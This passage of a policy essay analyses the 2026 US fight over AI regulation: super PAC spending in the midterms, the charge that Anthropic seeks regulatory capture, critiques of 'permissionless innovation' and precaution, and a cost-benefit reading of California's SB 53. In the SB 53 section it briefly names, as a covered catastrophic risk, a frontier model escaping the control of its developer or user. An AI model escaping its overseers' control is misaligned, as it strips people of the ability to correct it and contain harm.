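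Public First's best results were the elections of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Public First's founder, Carson, gave AI regulation too much credit by calling November "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Many of the winning campaigns were about data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills, and a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about whether a developer should report the theft of its weights.

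### Whether the winners will vote as their donors hope

The votes of the new members of Congress will be better evidence of influence than the number who won. Their statements so far are mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who got nearly $600,000 from Leading the Future's side, wants federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Obernolte also received its support, but he was already writing a preemption bill, so his case doesn't show whether the money changed his position.

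Others have moved away from the group. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". In Florida, the new governor, Byron Donalds, supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the same network praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertising may have made it easier for politicians to move away from the group, because those who won on it had promised voters nothing about AI.

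The group may not need a majority to stop a federal safety law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and Democrats will have 56. The same threshold makes it hard to pass a federal law that overrides the states, and until Congress passes one, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand.

### The charge against Anthropic

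David Sacks, the White House official who complained of fifty regulatory regimes, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic responded, when it announced its gift to Public First, that few organised groups supported AI safety while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". This explains why Anthropic gave the money but doesn't rebut the accusation, since a company seeking to capture its regulator could say the same.

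The state laws put few duties on newcomers and bind Anthropic itself, whereas regulatory capture would usually involve a rule that keeps newcomers out.

Anthropic could still gain in other ways. Suppose it already spends $20 million a year on safety testing and reports, and a rival of similar size spends $5 million. A law requiring $20 million of such work would cost the rival another $15 million and Anthropic nothing extra. Anthropic also keeps its best models closed, so rules that discourage open-weight releases would hurt some of its competitors more. Amodei has lobbied for a ban on selling powerful chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers.

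But the first of these advantages is hard to object to. If the testing is worth doing, the public gains when every large laboratory has to do it, and a company that already does it should want the others to bear the same cost. If it isn't, Sacks should be able to show that from the text of the law. The worry about open weights is more serious, because startups could lose the models they build on, and a company's good intentions wouldn't make up for that loss.

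### Changes of position in 2026

Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 partly because of his promises on AI. On a podcast that July, Horowitz described the policy he wanted in words close to Thierer's: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them" (reprinted in Techdirt). He compared rules on imagined future AI to banning cars in case somebody built one that went 500 miles an hour.

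In February 2026, Pigman wrote that the administration let companies release new models without any vetting. But by the end of June, Techdirt had run a headline saying that Trump was "Shutting Down AI". Business Insider reported more cautiously that the White House had slowed the release of some frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this had caused disagreements with the industry, according to Financial Express' *AI companies pour millions into US politics ahead of mid-term elections*.

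The delays, whatever their legal form, come closer to requiring permission than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does, since those laws let a developer go ahead once it publishes its plan. Under a statute, a company also knows in advance what it must do and can challenge the government in court. Case-by-case decisions favor companies that can get a meeting with officials, which startups usually can't. Defeating legislation therefore doesn't guarantee the freedom that a16z wanted. Winter and Bullock predicted something similar when they warned that an unprepared government would regulate harshly.

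In September 2026 OpenAI also asked for mandatory federal rules, and it separately asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main funders of a campaign against state laws. The donations were his own, so he and the company may hold different views. The positions are also compatible if OpenAI wants binding rules and mainly cares about helping to write them, which is Stan's interpretation.

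Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, but in September he reportedly backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. The network reported $34 million in cash on hand and had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, so lack of money probably doesn't explain why it stayed out of most close races. Sledge attributes this to its strategists realising how unpopular AI had become.

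Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, calls the industry's turn to state legislatures "reverse federalism". The strategy may offer a way around the deadlock in Congress. If more states copy the Illinois law, which OpenAI supported, the largest developers will have something close to a single national rulebook without federal preemption, but the startup with the hiring software would still face ten different audits.

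## Whether the phrases stand in for analysis

In the 2026 campaign, Leading the Future promised to support "pro-innovation candidates". Voters cannot tell from that phrase how a candidate would vote on a particular bill. Scholars have criticised "permissionless innovation" on similar grounds since at least 2015. They argue that people who use the phrase settle a question by labelling it when they should compare costs and benefits.

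Calling a bill "precautionary" often amounts to arguing that precaution stops progress, that the bill is precautionary because its duties apply before any harm, and that the bill would therefore stop progress. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument uses "precautionary" in two senses. A rule that makes developers prove safety before release might well stop progress, but a duty to publish a document is precautionary only in the much weaker sense that it applies before any harm.

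ECAEF, a European foundation that promotes free-market economics, comes close to this reasoning in *How America risks regulating itself*. The essay presents the dispute over AI laws as "a fundamental clash of philosophies" between permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle, and attributes more than 600 state bills from 2024 more to anxiety than to evidence of harm. But a reader who accepts either philosophy still doesn't know which of those bills would do more good than harm.

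The critics say that the phrase offers a false choice, that it conflates innovation with its purposes, and that its users present cautious people as enemies of technology.

### The false choice

Taylor Dotson, who studies the politics of technology at New Mexico Tech, makes the first complaint in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (2015). He argues that the phrase "permissionless innovation" assumes "a false binary between technological stasis and adaptation" to whatever innovators release. He bases this on a close reading of Thierer's book and related think-tank writing, and did not measure whether these works changed anyone's opinions.

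In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer grants that "many hybrid governance approaches" lie between his two poles, and says that what matters is which pole the law starts from. That position is reasonable, but it means the poles describe most bills poorly. SB 53, for example, starts from permission and then adds disclosure duties.

Dotson also thinks Thierer misuses Wildavsky, his main authority on trial and error. On Dotson's reading, Wildavsky wanted errors to be few and small enough to learn from, and reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harms. A developer that gives a new model to 200 customers, watches what goes wrong and then expands access follows this advice better than one that releases the model to everyone at once. A legislature could require staged release without making developers prove that their models are safe.

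The white paper *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (Rosner and Bakir, 2021) uses the EU's draft AI Act as its case study. The draft banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but relied on voluntary codes of conduct for systems that weren't high-risk, according to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Bakir's summary of the white paper. Rosner and Bakir conclude that a country can have both innovation and precautionary regulation. The draft shows that one law can ban some uses of AI and leave others almost unregulated, but it couldn't show that innovation would survive, because the law had not taken effect in 2021.

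Critics who speak of a false choice often combine two claims. The first, that policies lie on a spectrum, is plainly true, but there can still be a trade-off at every point between the extremes. The second, which is closer to what Bradford argues, is that good regulation reduces innovation little or not at all. Whether that holds depends on the rule, and research on the GDPR found at least some loss of investment.

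Safety advocates use the same all-or-nothing framing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote Vice President Vance's statement that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". They pair it with a statement by Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, that a European proposal to loosen digital rules "will let loose unsafe AI systems". Neither statement allows for a rule with small costs and small benefits, and a disclosure law may be such a rule.

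### What innovation is for

The second complaint comes from Yuval Goldfus, in *Permissionless Innovation – The Confusion of Means and Ends*, an essay for the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Goldfus starts from Thierer's claim that innovation is the most important cause of economic growth and higher living standards, which makes innovation a means to them. Goldfus argues that growth and living standards are themselves only means to a happy and flourishing life. An invention could therefore succeed by Thierer's measure and still leave people worse off.

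The essay's one extended example is online tracking. Many times a day, companies record what a person does online, mostly without her knowledge, and sometimes even the people who ordered the tracking don't know what happens to the data. Goldfus accepts that tracking may produce growth but doubts that it makes anyone's life better.

"Confusion" is too strong a word for Thierer's view, as Goldfus partly concedes by noting that Thierer never calls innovation an end in itself. Thierer expects permissionless innovation to make people healthier and happier, as well as to produce growth. So the two mostly disagree about how reliably new technology improves lives, which is a factual question. Thierer has the stronger case on average. But an average over all past inventions, which include both penicillin and leaded petrol, is little help in judging a particular one.

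The complaint is fairer when people count every lost product as the same kind of loss. If a privacy law shuts down an app that made money by selling its users' locations, the number of apps falls by one whether or not the users are better off.

Dotson adds that the gains and losses often go to different people. Thierer's account of Uber criticizes the taxi commissions, whereas Dotson looks at Alexandria Union Cab, a cooperative of about 225 drivers who paid lower dues than other drivers and had a say in running the company. Passengers might gain from Uber's arrival while these drivers lose, and a figure for total growth wouldn't show that. Dotson doesn't try to compare the size of the gains and losses, though, and passengers greatly outnumber drivers.

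Goldfus doesn't offer a comparison either. The essay ends by calling for regulation "even at the cost of slowing down innovation", but doesn't estimate how much innovation would slow. A legislator who took this advice couldn't tell whether a rule would slow innovation slightly or do ruinous damage to it.

### Precaution as hostility to technology

Rosner and Bakir, who studied how the two concepts developed and reviewed the harms of lightly regulated AI, make the third complaint. They say some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as "tantamount to luddism" to advance a "neoliberal and libertarian agenda". The project description in HDI Network Plus' *IoT, System Design and the Law* goes further and alleges a "coordinated discursive attack" on the precautionary principle.

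Examples of the language are easy to find. ITIF used to give an annual Luddite Award to people it considered enemies of innovation. The Conversation's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015) notes that Musk was nominated on the day his company SpaceX launched and landed a rocket. On the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer warned that proposals to audit algorithms would bring "Code Cops" and a "Mother, May I" regime. Stirling (2016), a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, complains more generally that critics of precaution use "colourful rhetoric" and pay "scant attention" to the form precaution takes in practice.

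None of this establishes coordination, since people who read the same books and work at similar think tanks tend to use the same words. An argument also isn't wrong just because it comes with an insult. One of the bills that prompted Thierer's "Code Cops" would have made large technology companies prove to outside auditors that their content moderation was politically neutral, and there are good reasons to keep the government out of that question. The nickname is harmful when people apply it to a different kind of audit, such as a check on whether a laboratory follows its own safety plan.

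Some advocates of caution do want less innovation. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto*, which calls the precautionary principle a "pernicious notion", cites academics who argue for "slow innovation" and "responsible stagnation". It is accurate to call those academics opponents of rapid innovation, but inaccurate to say the same of a senator who wants a company to publish its test results.

Rosner and Bakir also do some labelling. They tell policymakers to eliminate "straw man caricatures", but the summary describes permissionless innovation as presenting regulation as "the enemy of innovation", which leaves out Thierer's exceptions. They recommend that officials use the language of the precautionary principle more. That might make the word "precaution" respectable again, but it wouldn't show whether a given precaution is worth taking.

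### What an analysis would contain

An analysis of a frontier AI rule needs at least five things:

- the harm, and how likely it is without the rule
- how much of that harm the rule would prevent
- who pays to comply, and how much
- what people lose because useful products arrive late or never
- how the rule compares with the alternatives, including no new law

The first four supply the numbers for the choice between acting first and waiting.

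An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how high it would have to be for a rule's expected benefits to cover its costs. Some writers doubt that cost-benefit analysis is possible here, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that supports regulation, asks whether it has any role when the unknowns are large and the outcome might be devastating.

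The list does not favour opponents of regulation either. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution when AI systems are closely connected to other systems. If 5,000 hospitals and banks rely on the same model, one fault can affect them all before anyone can learn from the first case.

### The list applied to SB 53

SB 53 defines the harm fairly precisely. An incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a frontier model in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Neither the law's definitions nor its sponsors' arguments include any estimate of how likely these are.

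It is harder to judge how much the law reduces the danger. *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the law doesn't set a specific safety standard. A large developer has to describe its approach and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion. The law must therefore work mainly through embarrassment, whistleblowers and outside experts who read the documents. Large developers also have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. These could matter a lot, since an unreleased model did most of the damage in the 2026 break-ins, but the developers write them themselves.

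The official analyses give cost figures only for the state. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and about $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was based on the department receiving the incident reports, which the final bill sends to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The companies' costs have to be guessed. If ten developers each hired the ten extra staff assumed earlier, they would spend a total of $30 million a year, or $32 million with the state's costs included.

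The law should cause little delay, because it has no waiting period and a developer may publish its report on the day of release. But companies might still withhold some features or open-weight models, which could cost far more than the paperwork. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of such a loss, using an invented figure of $300 million a year.

| Damage from one catastrophe | The law pays for itself if it prevents one every … (cost of $32 million a year) | The same with $300 million a year in lost benefits |
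|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 31 years | 3 years |
| $10 billion | 310 years | 30 years |
| $100 billion | 3,100 years | 300 years |

Someone who thinks a $100 billion disaster is a realistic possibility can support SB 53 even if they expect it to have only a tiny effect. Someone who expects nothing worse than a $1 billion accident, and thinks the law will keep useful models off the market, should oppose it. They could agree on every line of the statute and still disagree about the size of the danger and the cost of lost products. The phrases "permissionless innovation" and "Little Tech" don't include an estimate of either.

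The last item is alternatives. California could have relied on the companies' voluntary commitments or on lawsuits, or waited for Congress. SB 53 partly allows for federal action. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the state may designate federal rules that are at least as strict, and that a developer that follows those rules meets the state's duty to report incidents.

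The next table shows what each camp has offered on these items in its main published arguments.

| Item | Permissionless innovation (Thierer) | Little Tech (a16z) | Sponsors of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and probability | Criteria for serious harm; no estimate | Accepts some testing for dangerous capabilities; no estimate | Harm defined; no probability |
| How much the rule prevents | Doubts about global controls; nothing specific to disclosure | Says rules should target use; no estimate | A plausible mechanism; no estimate |
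| Who pays | Missing | A sound general argument about fixed costs; no figure for this law | Calls the burden "minimal"; no figure for companies |
| Losses from delay | A general argument; no figure | An appeal to competition with China; no estimate of the delay | Missing |
| Alternatives | Supplied: soft law, lawsuits, existing agencies | Supplied: existing law, a national standard | Partly supplied: a comparison with voluntary commitments |

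The opponents address alternatives best. Their most surprising gap is on delay, since lost innovation is central to their case. In a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer warns that the wrong default could leave important AI applications "never getting off the drawing board", but he doesn't say how many or what they would be worth. The opponents' largest figure, CCIA's $600 billion for federal preemption, covers state AI laws in general, not SB 53 specifically.

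Some opponents call the risks speculative instead of estimating their probability. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, said SB 1047 would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Any danger that hasn't happened is speculative by definition, so the word doesn't distinguish a 10 percent chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

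### The defence

Thierer anticipated much of this criticism. In his 2017 essay on the phrase's meaning, he admitted that its defenders often fail to define it and use it as "a sort of shorthand" for something like "don't rush to regulate". He also said that difficulty "should not serve as an excuse" for skipping benefit-cost analysis. He had already asked for such analysis in a 2014 Robohub article about a proposed robotics commission, so it would be unfair to accuse him of wanting a slogan to replace it.

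But his request requires analysis only from people who want a restriction. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they will always lose, however large the danger is, and the demand for analysis then only restates the default against restrictions.

The best reply is that legislators need a default, because no legislature has the staff to analyse every AI bill properly. Rejecting bills that lack evidence will save a lot of time and get most cases right, though it will do worst on rare and severe dangers. A sensible legislature would therefore apply the default to ordinary bills and reserve its analysis for the few that concern catastrophes.

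A short slogan can still summarize an argument fairly. "Little Tech" does this for the argument about fixed costs when it is applied to ten different state audits of hiring software, but it becomes a substitute for that argument when applied to the main duties in SB 53, which small firms don't bear.

Holbrook and Briggle, who compare the precautionary principle with its "proactionary" opposite, distinguish between using a principle to guide a decision and letting it settle the decision in advance. One test is whether people change their minds when the facts change. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped its independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes should have reassured any opponents who were worried about costs.

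The evidence is mixed. In September 2025 the Assembly committee listed Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposing the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, which implies that some version would have satisfied them. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### The same test for safety advocates

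"Guardrails" is at least as vague as "permissionless innovation". It can mean a licence, an annual audit or a label showing a model's release date. Hardly anyone wants to oppose something called a guardrail, but a candidate who promises guardrails has not said what a company would have to do, what accident that would prevent or who would pay.

Eguiluz and colleagues argue by definition in their position paper defending the EU AI Act. They say that in the paper "innovation is inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". If a product that violates people's rights isn't innovation, then a law that blocks it blocks no innovation, and the fourth item on the list is removed before anyone has measured it. This is the reverse of defining precaution as a demand for proof that a product is harmless.

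They also offer evidence. In 1959, they write, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit this improvement of more than a thousandfold to stricter regulation. But engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, only partly because of the rules. An objection to Thierer's crediting the internet boom to light regulation would apply here too.

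Their other main example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led Congress to tighten drug testing in 1962. They describe the new law's benefits but not its drawbacks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention the usual complaint, that stricter review produced a "drug lag" in which patients waited longer for useful medicines. The law may well have been worth it, but judging that requires counting both the babies it protected and the patients who waited.

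The sponsors of SB 53 did better because they explained how disclosure was meant to help. But in their letter in the Senate analysis, they claim that the bill would put "no burden on smaller companies", which overlooks the lighter duties of frontier developers below the revenue threshold. They also call the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If that is right, the law would add little burden but also little immediate safety, and most of its benefit must come from stopping companies from abandoning what they already do.

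The law's supporters have a good answer to the objection that probabilities are missing, which is that the law would help to collect the evidence. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents that developers report. But to satisfy opponents, legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, which will reduce the evidence available to people who want it before they regulate.
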